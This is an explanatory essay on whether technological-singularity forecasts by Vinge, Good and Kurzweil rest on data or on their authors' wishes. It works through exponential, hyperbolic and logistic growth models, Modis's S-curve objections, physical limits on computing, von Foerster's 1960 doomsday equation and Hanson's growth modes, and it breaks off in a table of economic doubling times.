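# Are forecasts of a technological singularity based on data or on what their authors want?

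## What a singularity forecast says, and the two objections to it

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technical progress becomes too fast for people to follow or foresee. In most versions, people build an artificial intelligence more capable than themselves, it designs a better one, and invention outpaces human understanding. For decades, forecasters have predicted when this will happen, and the best-known dates fall in the first half of this century. Some critics argue that nothing in nature grows ever faster without end, so the growth trends behind these dates must eventually slow. Others suspect that the dates depend less on those trends than on the forecasters' wish to live long enough to enjoy the singularity.

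### What the word covers

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did much to popularize the word "singularity." In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) quoted two older statements of the idea and added one of his own.

The older of the two is about accelerating change. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. Because of this acceleration, history seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's account gives no date and doesn't mention thinking machines. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea back to the historian Henry Adams, who started from the doubling of coal output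 and in 1909 expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of machines that design machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the passage that Vinge reproduced, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines, and there would be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody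 did, but the missed date does not refute his argument, which depends on the easily overlooked premise that improvements do not get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them.

Vinge's own contribution was the idea that prediction would fail. He chose the word "singularity" because the event would be a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared it to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, whereas people can try things out in their heads, thousands of times faster, and he thought a superhuman mind would be ahead of us by a similar margin. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after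 2030, a range he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

The most quoted dates come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that AI would match people across most intellectual tasks, or reach "human-level", by 2029. He predicted the singularity for 2045, describing it as "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" in which human and machine intelligence merge. He repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024, two years before several technology executives began to say that the singularity had already started.

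These ideas share a name but partly conflict. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil continues his curves unchanged past the arrival of superhuman machines, whereas Vinge thought curves stop being useful at that point and Good expected a sudden upswing there. Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories of the singularity. A predicted date therefore means little unless we know which event it refers to. Most dated predictions concern human-level AI, which is easier to recognise than the end of predictability.

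### Three patterns of growth

A dated forecast is usually based on a growth curve. The simplest way to tell these curves apart is by their doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to become twice as large.

In exponential growth, the doubling time never changes. The standard example is Moore's law, the rule of thumb for how computer chips improve. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, describes it as a doubling every 18 months, or about 60 percent growth a year. Fifty years of that makes 33 doublings, a gain of roughly ten-billion-fold. The gain is huge but finite, and it would still be finite at any later date, so an exponential curve has no moment at which anything special happens.

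Hyperbolic growth does have a singularity, because each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose a quantity takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and so on, halving each time. This infinite series of waits adds up to twenty years, so the formula reaches infinity twenty years after the start. The simplest such formula is x = C/(T − t), where t is the date, T is the date it reaches infinity and C is a constant. Its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity, whereas an exponential's stays constant. Good's loop would behave this way if machines twice as capable improved their successors at twice the percentage rate.

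Hardly anyone expects a literal infinity. Kurzweil says that his singularity only looks infinite from a limited standpoint, and the Princeton post's author knows of no theoretical basis for a literal one in machine intelligence. A commentary from the Institute for Advanced Study attributes the idea to a misreading of physics, where infinities in the mathematics do not imply infinities in the world. A hyperbolic date can still be informative. The formula cannot hold all the way to T, so if growth really has been hyperbolic, the pattern has to change before then, perhaps to slower growth.

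Logistic growth follows an S-curve with a ceiling. According to the physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis, the quantity grows in proportion to both the growth already achieved and the growth still to come. His example is rabbits in a fenced-off field, which multiply freely until grass runs short. The early part of the curve looks exponential because the doubling time is almost constant. The doubling time then lengthens, and once the quantity has passed half its ceiling, it cannot double again.

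### The two objections

Modis is also the most persistent advocate of the objection from limits. Modis (2012) argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that every natural growth process that looks exponential eventually turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. The objection is strongest as a point about evidence. An exponential and the early part of an S-curve fit the same data about equally well, so a forecaster cannot tell from decades of steady doubling which one he is on. If he extends the exponential, he needs some further reason to think the limit is far away. According to Modis, Kurzweil accepts that his curves will level off but replies that this will happen only after the singularity, when it no longer matters, so the two disagree about timing.

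The objection that growth must hit a ceiling defeats a forecast if "singularity" means literally infinite growth. But Good and Vinge require only machines well beyond human ability, and the ceiling could as easily be above that level as below it.

The objection that these forecasts reflect desire starts with the forecasters' ages. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that colleagues who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers expected the technology to arrive just before they were due to die, and she gave a talk about it in 1993. The journalist Joel Garreau saw the same pattern in predictions about other technologies. The writer Kevin Kelly stated it as a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (The Technium, 2007): most favourable predictions about future technology will fall within the predictor's own lifetime. In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher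 François Chollet sarcastically calls this convenient timing "just a weird coincidence that ought to be ignored".

A forecaster's wishes can make his forecast uninformative, even though wanting something doesn't make him wrong about it. If his age alone determined the date he predicted, he would have named the same year whatever the state of the technology, and we could learn nothing about the technology from his forecast. The same reasoning applies to other stakes, such as money or professional standing.

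Critics often make both objections together. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) discussed devices that let people send signals from the brain to a computer. Their speed rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts extended the trend to predict that the devices would match the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that sending the bits takes intense concentration, a limit that the trend line leaves out. This is a good objection from limits. But he also called such extrapolation wishful thinking, which is a claim about the enthusiasts' minds, and the bit rates are not evidence for it. Someone can extend a trend too far without having a stake in the result, or be eager for the result and still extend the trend correctly.

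### Where a forecast comes from, and whether it is right

Neither objection settles whether a particular forecast is true. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy, and some past technology forecasts with suspect origins came true while others did not.

Modis himself supplies a forecast that rested on data and failed. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the number of internet users and concluded that the American share would level off at about 72 percent of the population. It now stands at around 92 percent, as Fisher and Severini report. They add that Modis had called the figure notional and had allowed that later data could shift the curve. Still, he had numbers, a standard formula and no obvious wish for the internet to stop growing, and he was off by twenty points. (It is also a warning about the objection from limits. Knowing that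 a ceiling exists is much easier than knowing where it is.)

Wanting a forecast to come true can help make it true, at least when the people who want it control the budgets. Moore's law described the chip industry well for decades, partly because, as Nordmann notes, the industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums on research to keep up with it. Something similar could happen with AI. Fisher and Severini argue that if AI of human breadth does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

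When a forecaster gives reasons, as Vinge did with hardware trends, a reader can check them without considering the forecaster's hopes. Motive matters more when he offers only a date and his own authority. The reader then has no reasons to check, so it is sensible to ask what the forecaster stands to gain and how his earlier predictions turned out. Even then, bad answers are a reason to disregard the forecast but not to believe the opposite.

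Fisher and Severini doubt that evidence can settle the wider dispute over AI, which they regard as mostly philosophical. They list three questions behind it that they think science cannot answer: whether intelligence without biology is possible, how far ahead it is reasonable to predict, and whether innovation will speed up or stall. They are probably right that no single dataset will end the argument, but the claims in the two objections are narrower, and people can test them.

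One way to test the objection from desire is to compare predicted dates with the predictors' ages. If people choose dates that fall within their own lives, older forecasters should expect a shorter wait. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and expected wait in a collection of predictions of human-level AI. A perfect inverse relation would be −1, and no correlation would be 0. This is strong evidence against the law for human-level AI, but weaker evidence against what Maes noticed, since she was looking at people who hoped to copy their minds into machines. Even a strong correlation would not have proved wishful thinking. Kelly suggested another cause, that people find it hard to picture the world after their own death and so place their predictions before it. Isolating desire requires experiments that give some people a stake in an outcome and others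 none, or comparisons between forecasters who welcome the singularity and forecasters who dread it. A forecaster's track record, the share of his earlier predictions that came true, helps with the more practical question of whether to listen to him.

Testing the objection from limits requires measurements of growth. Long-run data on population and economic output can show whether doubling times have been shrinking, holding steady or lengthening. Good's loop depends on the premise that each further doubling of research effort brings as much improvement as the one before, and studies of research can test this. Vinge predicted that if the singularity was not coming, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people had failed to automate the increasingly complex work of design.

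Modis has proposed his own test. Twenty years earlier he had compiled 28 milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet, and supporters of the singularity used their accelerating sequence as part of their case. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) points out that under the exponential trend, five new milestones should have appeared by now, and he finds none. His S-curve puts the next two at around 2033 and 2078. The test is weakened by its reliance on Modis, a party to the dispute, to judge what counts as a milestone. But even if today's AI is counted, only one of the five expected milestones has appeared.

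## Why runaway growth must end, and why that does not say when

Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth differ only in how the speed of growth is assumed to depend on the size already reached. Writing these assumptions as equations shows which kinds of growth run to infinity and which stop at a ceiling. The equations also show how much a forecaster must know to predict when a trend will end, which is more than either side in this dispute usually knows.

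### Three equations

Let x be the quantity that grows, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and let t be the time in years. Exponential growth assumes that x rises in proportion to its own size:

dx/dt = rx, which gives x = x₀e^(rt)

Here x₀ is the starting value and r is the growth rate. The doubling time is 0.693/r, no matter how large x becomes. At 5 percent a year, x doubles every 13.9 years.

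Hyperbolic growth, in its simplest form, assumes that x rises in proportion to its own square:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t)

The denominator of that fraction reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀), where x becomes infinite. If x₀ is 1 and k is 0.05, growth begins at 5 percent a year. Doubling from any size x takes 1/(2kx) years, so the doubling times are the earlier series of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which adds up to 20 years. An exponential that starts at the same 5 percent has grown only 2.7-fold by then.

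The square is the simplest case. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) discusses a more general equation, dx/dt = gx^φ, which economists have used to model the growth of knowledge. Any exponent φ above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date, but the date depends heavily on the exponent. If growth again starts at 5 percent, an exponent of 2 gives infinity after 20 years, 1.5 after 40 years and 1.1 after 200. An exponent of exactly 1 gives ordinary exponential growth, which does not reach infinity at any finite date. A forecaster therefore cannot work out a date just from knowing that growth feeds on itself.

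An even smaller change to an equation can determine whether growth becomes infinite. Sandberg describes models by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which computers help to design better computers. If x grows at a rate proportional to x(1 + log x), it accelerates enormously but stays finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, x reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the singularity, discussed these models with Moravec and Vinge. He found an exponent above 1 hard to justify and leaned towards the version without a mathematical singularity, because infinite information seemed so unlikely.

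Critics sometimes confuse exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, with hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess follows a series of ever shorter doubling times to a point some 27 years ahead, where one doubling takes about eight hours. He calls the result absurd and wrongly attributes it to the nature of exponential trends.

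The third equation adds a ceiling, K:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), which gives x = K/(1 + (K/x₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

While x is small compared with K, the bracket in the first expression is almost 1 and growth is almost exponential. The yearly increase in x is largest when x reaches half of K, and it shrinks after that.

Nothing made of matter can follow the first two curves forever, and Sandberg gives a short proof. Even if a civilisation spread in all directions at the speed of light, the volume of space it reached would grow only as the cube of the time elapsed, and exponential growth eventually exceeds cubic growth. After a century, the next doubling of volume would take another 26 years, and after a thousand years it would take 260. Sandberg thinks the case is less clear for knowledge or culture, which need not use up resources at the same rate.

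### What physicists make of an infinity

Physicists often find infinities in their equations and treat them as a sign that the model has failed. Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, gives the example of the atom. Physicists first pictured electrons circling the nucleus as planets circle the sun. Calculation showed that such electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, with the distance falling to zero and the attraction rising to infinity. Physicists concluded that the planetary picture was missing something, and over the next few decades they worked out quantum theory, in which the collapse does not happen. Hut, an astrophysicist, regards the infinite density at the centre of a black hole in the same way, as a placeholder for a theory that nobody has yet.

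The equation dx/dt = kx² can be read the same way. It leaves out energy, raw materials and the time an experiment takes, and a modeller can no longer ignore these near the date when x becomes infinite. World population followed a hyperbolic formula until about 1970 and then fell below it.

Sandberg quotes economists who reject any equation that produces infinite knowledge in a finite time, which leaves them with only the exponential. He objects that no simplified model holds for ever. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and how well a growth model fits past and present growth matters more than whether it breaks down at some future date. That seems right, but it does little to help predict what will happen on that date.

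Hut's criticism does not quite apply to Kurzweil. Hut's example of a trend extrapolated too far is Moore's law, which is exponential and so never becomes infinite at any finite date. Kurzweil (2006) also explained, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, that his metaphor was the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole that outsiders have difficulty seeing past, and densities there are finite. Kurzweil and his critics therefore disagree about how high a finite curve can rise.

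### Modis's argument from the knee

Modis thinks runaway growth cannot go far. He attacked Kurzweil's book for lack of rigour in a review, *The Singularity Myth*, and later set out what he considers his simplest and most fundamental argument in *There Will Be No Singularity*. He starts from the premise that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve, then asks how far up that curve a trend can be when it starts to look explosive, the point Kurzweil calls the "knee".

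To estimate how far a trend can have grown while still looking exponential, Modis compares an S-curve with the exponential it resembles at the start. The exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p), where p is the share of the ceiling the S-curve has reached. At 13 percent of the ceiling, the exponential is 15 percent higher, and Modis thinks nobody could still confuse the two. A trend that still looks exponential has therefore reached at most 13 percent of its ceiling. He also maintains that nothing can seriously affect society before it reaches 10 percent of its final size, just as a seedling less than a tenth of the height of the grown tree can still be eaten by rabbits. A trend at its knee must then be between 10 and 13 percent of its ceiling, and can still grow by a factor of 7 to 10. Modis can think of no current trend that would be alarming if it grew that much more.

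A pure exponential has no knee. A blog post on Kurzweil's book, *singularity is near* (2005), points out that the bend moves whenever someone redraws the curve at a different scale. It always appears near the right-hand edge, so the take-off always seems recent. Kelly similarly calls the apparent singularity an illusion of how people plot the chart, in a post on The Technium. Modis also accepts this, noting that an exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

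Kurzweil also concedes that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but he defends the knee of the curve as a point where the consequences change. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million and changed how people lived, although both periods were three doublings and the curve had the same shape in each.

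This defence of the knee undermines Modis's lower limit. The later internet mattered because of its absolute size, which does not show what fraction of its ceiling it had reached. To conclude that only a factor of ten remains, Modis needs independent proof that a trend is at 10 to 13 percent of its ceiling, and the fact that people have begun to notice it is not such proof.

His own three cases do not supply it either. He puts the knee of American oil production in the early 1930s, at 7 percent of the eventual total, and the knee of world population at 8 percent. Both are below his lower limit. His third case is Moore's law, where he takes the industry's expectation of three more generations of chips, reckons that this means at most an eightfold gain, and concludes that chips had reached about 12.5 percent of the ceiling. Here the ceiling comes from a forecast, so the case cannot confirm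 the rule. The forecast was also too low. Modis drew his S-curve for microprocessors on a chart whose scale stops at 10 billion transistors. The Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has 80 billion. (It is a graphics processor, so the comparison with Modis's Intel chips is loose, but an eightfold overshoot is a lot to explain away.)

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

A made-up example shows how little we can learn from an early trend. A quantity starts at 1 and initially doubles every year. We can compare its growth under a ceiling of 1,000, under a ceiling of 1,000,000, and with no ceiling.

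| Years | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 32 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,728 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 999 | 511,856 | 1,048,576 |

The two curves' ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, but after five years the data differ by only 3 percent. A measurement error of a few percent would hide that difference. By year ten the curves are easy to tell apart, but the lower one has already passed half its ceiling.

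By this reckoning, the warning always comes late, because a curve reaches Modis's 13 percent mark less than three doubling times before it reaches half its ceiling, whatever the ceiling is. In the example, the lower curve reaches the mark just after year seven and the higher one just after year seventeen. If a technology doubles every two years, a forecaster who spotted the bend at once would have about five and a half years before the technology reached half its ceiling.

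In practice he would probably spot it later, because he doesn't know the true exponential. He has to fit one to his data, and fitting adjusts the curve to match them. Modis reports that an exponential fits American oil production about as well as an S-curve does from 1859 until 1951, when production had reached around 20 percent of the ceiling.

In simulations with a colleague, Modis found that a ceiling estimated from the beginning of an S-curve could be wrong by up to 75 percent either way, at a 90 percent confidence level. His two fits to world population suggest that the error can be even larger. Using data from 1900 to 2009, he gets a curve that levels off at or below 10 billion people. Using data from the time of Christ to 2000, in steps of fifty years, he gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, more than a hundred times higher. He reconciles the two by suggesting that further S-curves could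 follow the present one. That may be so, but the first ceiling would then be only a temporary limit.

Fitting an S-curve does sometimes predict the limit of growth before growth stops. Modis fitted one to American AIDS deaths up to 1988, when some forecasters feared for the survival of the species, and projected that the disease would level off at 2.3 percent of all deaths. Later data matched his projection, and growth had essentially ended by 1995. Presumably the data had already begun to bend when he fitted the curve, after which each new year quickly narrows the range of possible ceilings. New data doesn't narrow the range this way for computing trends that still look straight on a logarithmic chart.

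### How far computers are from the limits of physics

When the data cannot reveal a ceiling, a forecaster has to look elsewhere, and physics sets several limits on computing. The loosest comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd. His *Ultimate physical limits to computation* calculates how fast a one-kilogram computer could run if it turned all its mass into energy and used all that energy for logic. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum energy for an operation of a given speed, which limits the computer to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The machine would be a plasma at around a billion degrees. To get rid of its own errors, it would have to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

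Lloyd does not expect anyone to build this. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing about one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Even counting the thousands of logical steps in each of those, Lloyd's figure is more than 10²⁰ times higher.

The speed of light sets a different limit. Light travels 16 centimetres during one tick of an H100's clock, so the distant parts of a large machine cannot exchange results at every step. A bigger computer can do more things at once, but it won't speed up a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the last.

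Energy is a much nearer limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends only on temperature. Current chips use far more energy than this minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical figures for CMOS, the technology used in nearly all current processors.

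| Operation | Energy in joules |
| --- | --- |
| Erasing one bit at room temperature (Landauer's minimum) | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Switching one transistor reliably, at the estimated limit | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Switching one logic gate today | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation today | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Moving one bit across a chip today | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Moving one bit off a chip today | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ |

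Moving a bit across the chip takes about four times as much energy as doing the arithmetic, so Ho and colleagues had to estimate how far engineers could shorten the wires and lower the voltage, as well as how little energy a transistor could use. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. They assume that a 16-bit operation uses sixteen times as much energy, so the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement. One standard deviation of uncertainty is roughly a factor of five in either direction.

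Leading AI chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) and its *AI energy use* page, updated in 2026. At that rate, the estimated 200-fold gain still available would take about 16 years. Counting from 2023, chips would reach the limit around 2039, or between 2034 and 2044 if the estimate is off by a factor of five. Present chip technology may well reach its limit, then, before 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

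This limit would stop the price of computing from falling. However cheap the hardware became, each operation would still cost at least as much as the electricity it used. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Total computing could still grow, because companies can go on buying more chips and electricity. Epoch AI finds that demand for computing is growing faster than efficiency.

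It is also uncertain whether computers must obey Landauer's minimum. Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must give off this much heat, whereas the mathematician John von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle do everything with operations that lose no information. Engineers call this reversible computing, because the inputs can always be worked out from the outputs. Lloyd mentions working circuits of this type, but Ho and colleagues leave them out of their estimate because they are very hard to make with current chip technology.

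Even a firm physical limit gives only a rough date. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) found that the energy efficiency of processors had doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009 and would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years unless designers switched to reversible computing. But Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the period after 2000. At that rate, the same improvement would take 26 to 103 years.

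### A ceiling far above human level

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that physical limits on growth do not rule out a singularity. He considers a "speed explosion" in which machines do the designing and computing speed doubles every two years of their working time. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now run twice as fast, and after four years speed is infinite. Chalmers agrees that infinite speed is physically impossible. But he thinks it unlikely that human thought is anywhere near the physical limits, and that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to stop just short of them. If he is right, machines could go far beyond us before levelling off, and he would still call that a singularity.

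His argument requires only a limited number of self-improvement steps. Suppose that, on some scale, each generation of machines is 10 percent more capable than its designers and a hundredfold gain counts as superintelligence. Then 49 generations are enough, even if improvement stops there. Vinge, in a comment printed with Modis's 2012 chapter, also reduces the question to what level of computing and software would be enough and whether progress will reach it.

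The hardware estimates support Chalmers. Kurzweil estimates that simulating all the regions of a human brain would take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second, at least 24 powers of ten below Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter. Modis expects computing power to stop growing well below Lloyd's figure, mostly because demand will run out, as it has for faster cars and thinner pocket calculators, though there is no sign of this so far. He thinks Kurzweil's ultimate figure of 10⁵⁰ operations a second is too high by at least 25 powers of ten. That could still leave 10²⁵, a billion times Kurzweil's higher estimate for one brain.

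Chalmers considers software a bigger bottleneck than hardware. He thinks that if anything stops the process, it will most likely be motivation, because people or machines may choose not to build the next generation or may prevent others from doing so. Self-improvement could also fail even if everyone wants it to continue, and he considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of that kind. If the first generation gains 10 percent, the next 5 and the next 2.5, the gains add up to only about 21 percent however many generations follow. Intelligence would then level off just above the human level, far below the physical limit. We can't rule this out from Lloyd's numbers or from the shape of a growth curve.

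### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil agrees with Modis that individual technologies follow S-curves, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson acknowledges in *The Singularity Is Far*, an essay otherwise sceptical of Kurzweil's optimism. In his own reply to Modis, Kurzweil protests that his book makes the same point in almost the same language. He claims that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes as far as they could, then moved to transistors and later to integrated circuits. He counts at least four such changes in the history of computing. He thinks the measure to watch is how much calculation a dollar buys, and by his analysis of the physics, it can still improve "trillions fold".

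He adds that better methods can raise performance without better hardware. In one example, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Computers could therefore keep improving for a time after chips reach their limits.

Modis has two answers. One is that successive S-curves add up to a larger S-curve, which also levels off. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three waves. This is plausible, but the same difficulty remains, because early data on the larger curve won't show where it will level off either.

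His other answer is more useful because it includes a prediction. He argues that growth is slow between one S-curve and the next, for about as long as the rapid growth before it lasted. In 2012 he expected microchip improvement to slow for about twenty years, with a new round of growth starting slowly from around 2030. If he is right, forecasters cannot assume that exponential growth will continue smoothly from one technology to the next.

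The lull has not shown up in the chips that matter for AI. Ho and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of graphics processors doubled about every 2.7 years over the fifteen years to 2023, a gain of nearly fifty-fold. That is slower than the doubling every year and a half that computers achieved before 2000, so Modis was right to expect that the old pace would not last, but efficiency still grew exponentially. Pauses aren't inevitable, because if engineers develop the successor while the old technology is still improving, the second curve can start to climb before the first one flattens.

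Whether a successor will be ready next time is an engineering question. Kurzweil accepted this in his 2006 response, writing that extending an exponential is valid only if technologies to support it are available and will not saturate. The next technology on his list was three-dimensional chips, which manufacturers now make. Stacking circuits shortens some of the wires, but the transistors still lose energy as heat each time they switch, so the limit that Ho and colleagues calculated should apply to stacked chips too. Getting past it would take reversible computing or some other departure from present designs, and the four earlier changes of technology are only limited evidence that one will arrive on time.

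## What long series of population and economic output show

Equations alone cannot show which kind of growth humanity has followed, so forecasters use the longest records available, which are estimates of past population and economic output. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot used population estimates in *Doomsday* (Science, 1960) to calculate that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

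### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his co-authors reasoned that a larger human population might grow faster than a small one, because people can talk to each other, copy inventions and join forces against hunger and disease. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, like the rabbits in Modis's field, and their numbers follow an S-curve. If von Foerster's group is right, human growth can't be reliably predicted from the growth of fruit flies or rabbits.

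They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date. Because 0.99 is so close to 1, this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. Each doubling takes about half the time left before the end date. The estimates typically lay within about 7 percent of the curve. Von Foerster and colleagues also worked out what earlier rulers could have predicted with the same formula and the evidence of their day. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of the 1960 date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30.

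The table compares the formula with the United Nations' current estimates, both in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The forecast did well for three decades, and at first it underestimated the population. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, about halfway to doomsday, the world had slightly more people than the formula predicted. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the forecast first showed signs of failing around 1993.

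Population growth fell behind the formula before the total did. The growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to the economist David Roodman. The formula required about 1.7 percent in 1968 and 2.9 percent by 1993. In 1993 the actual rate was around 1.5 percent, about half what the formula required, yet the total still matched because fast growth in the 1960s had put the population ahead. The growth rate is therefore the better first check on a hyperbolic forecast, since the total can stay on course for decades after growth stops accelerating.

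The acceleration stopped because people had fewer children. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. The 1960 paper did discuss family size, but as something society would have to control. It put the birth rate needed for a steady population at about half the rate at the time. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The total has kept rising because people live longer and the population is young. Critics who say that runaway growth must slow were right about population, but the slowdown did not come from a physical limit such as a shortage of food or room.

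### How serious the date was

The exact day was a joke. Cohen explained to Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gives its date an error of plus or minus 5.5 years. If we move the date when the formula's population becomes infinite to the middle of 2032 and leave the other constants alone, the formula still puts today's population above 30 billion. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, gives the actual figure as around 8.3 billion and reports that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates.

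People still dispute how much of the rest was a joke. As the date approached, Science published a reflection by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, on the paper's modelling innovation, early success and eventual failure. Rocha (2026) objected in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that Birchenall had missed the humour. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, and remembers its purpose as showing that a model with fixed behaviour was hopeless and that humanity should act on population before finite resources forced it to. When the paper came out, Time magazine similarly said that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinity and was using it to argue for birth control.

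The paper mostly supports this. Its subtitle makes the prediction conditional on past growth continuing, and it ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. But Rocha goes too far in suggesting that von Foerster's larger point was the failure of induction from past data. Von Foerster and his coauthors also wrote that technology had kept people fed for over 100 generations and would, "with considerable confidence", do so for at least three more. That prediction is also an induction from past data, and so far it has been more accurate than the equation.

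Von Foerster was trying to prevent the event he predicted, an obvious motive but not the one critics usually suspect. One of the measures he favoured was a heavy tax on families with more than two children. His cause explains the theatrical presentation, and the day was his birthday, but the year came mostly from the population figures. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, suspects that von Foerster and his co-authors first picked the end date somewhat informally, because fitting all three constants at once would have been hard with a slide rule. Either way, a reader in 1990 who knew all about von Foerster's motives would still have had to look at birth rates to find out what was wrong with the forecast.

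### A few sudden accelerations

After population growth slowed, economists who wanted a long record turned to economic output. For most of history, population and output had grown together, because people lived close to subsistence and any gain in production soon supported more people. In the last century or so, families have become smaller while each person produces far more. So gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, kept growing fast after population growth had begun to slow.

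The economist Robin Hanson used estimates of world product to challenge the idea of a single smooth acceleration. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) uses 54 estimates going back to two million BC. Hanson took most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long and replaced the oldest with population figures based on genetic evidence. The best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004, four years after the revision, and missed the data by 10 percent on average. A combination of three exponentials missed by 1.7 percent.

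| Way of life | Doubling time of output | When it became the larger part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

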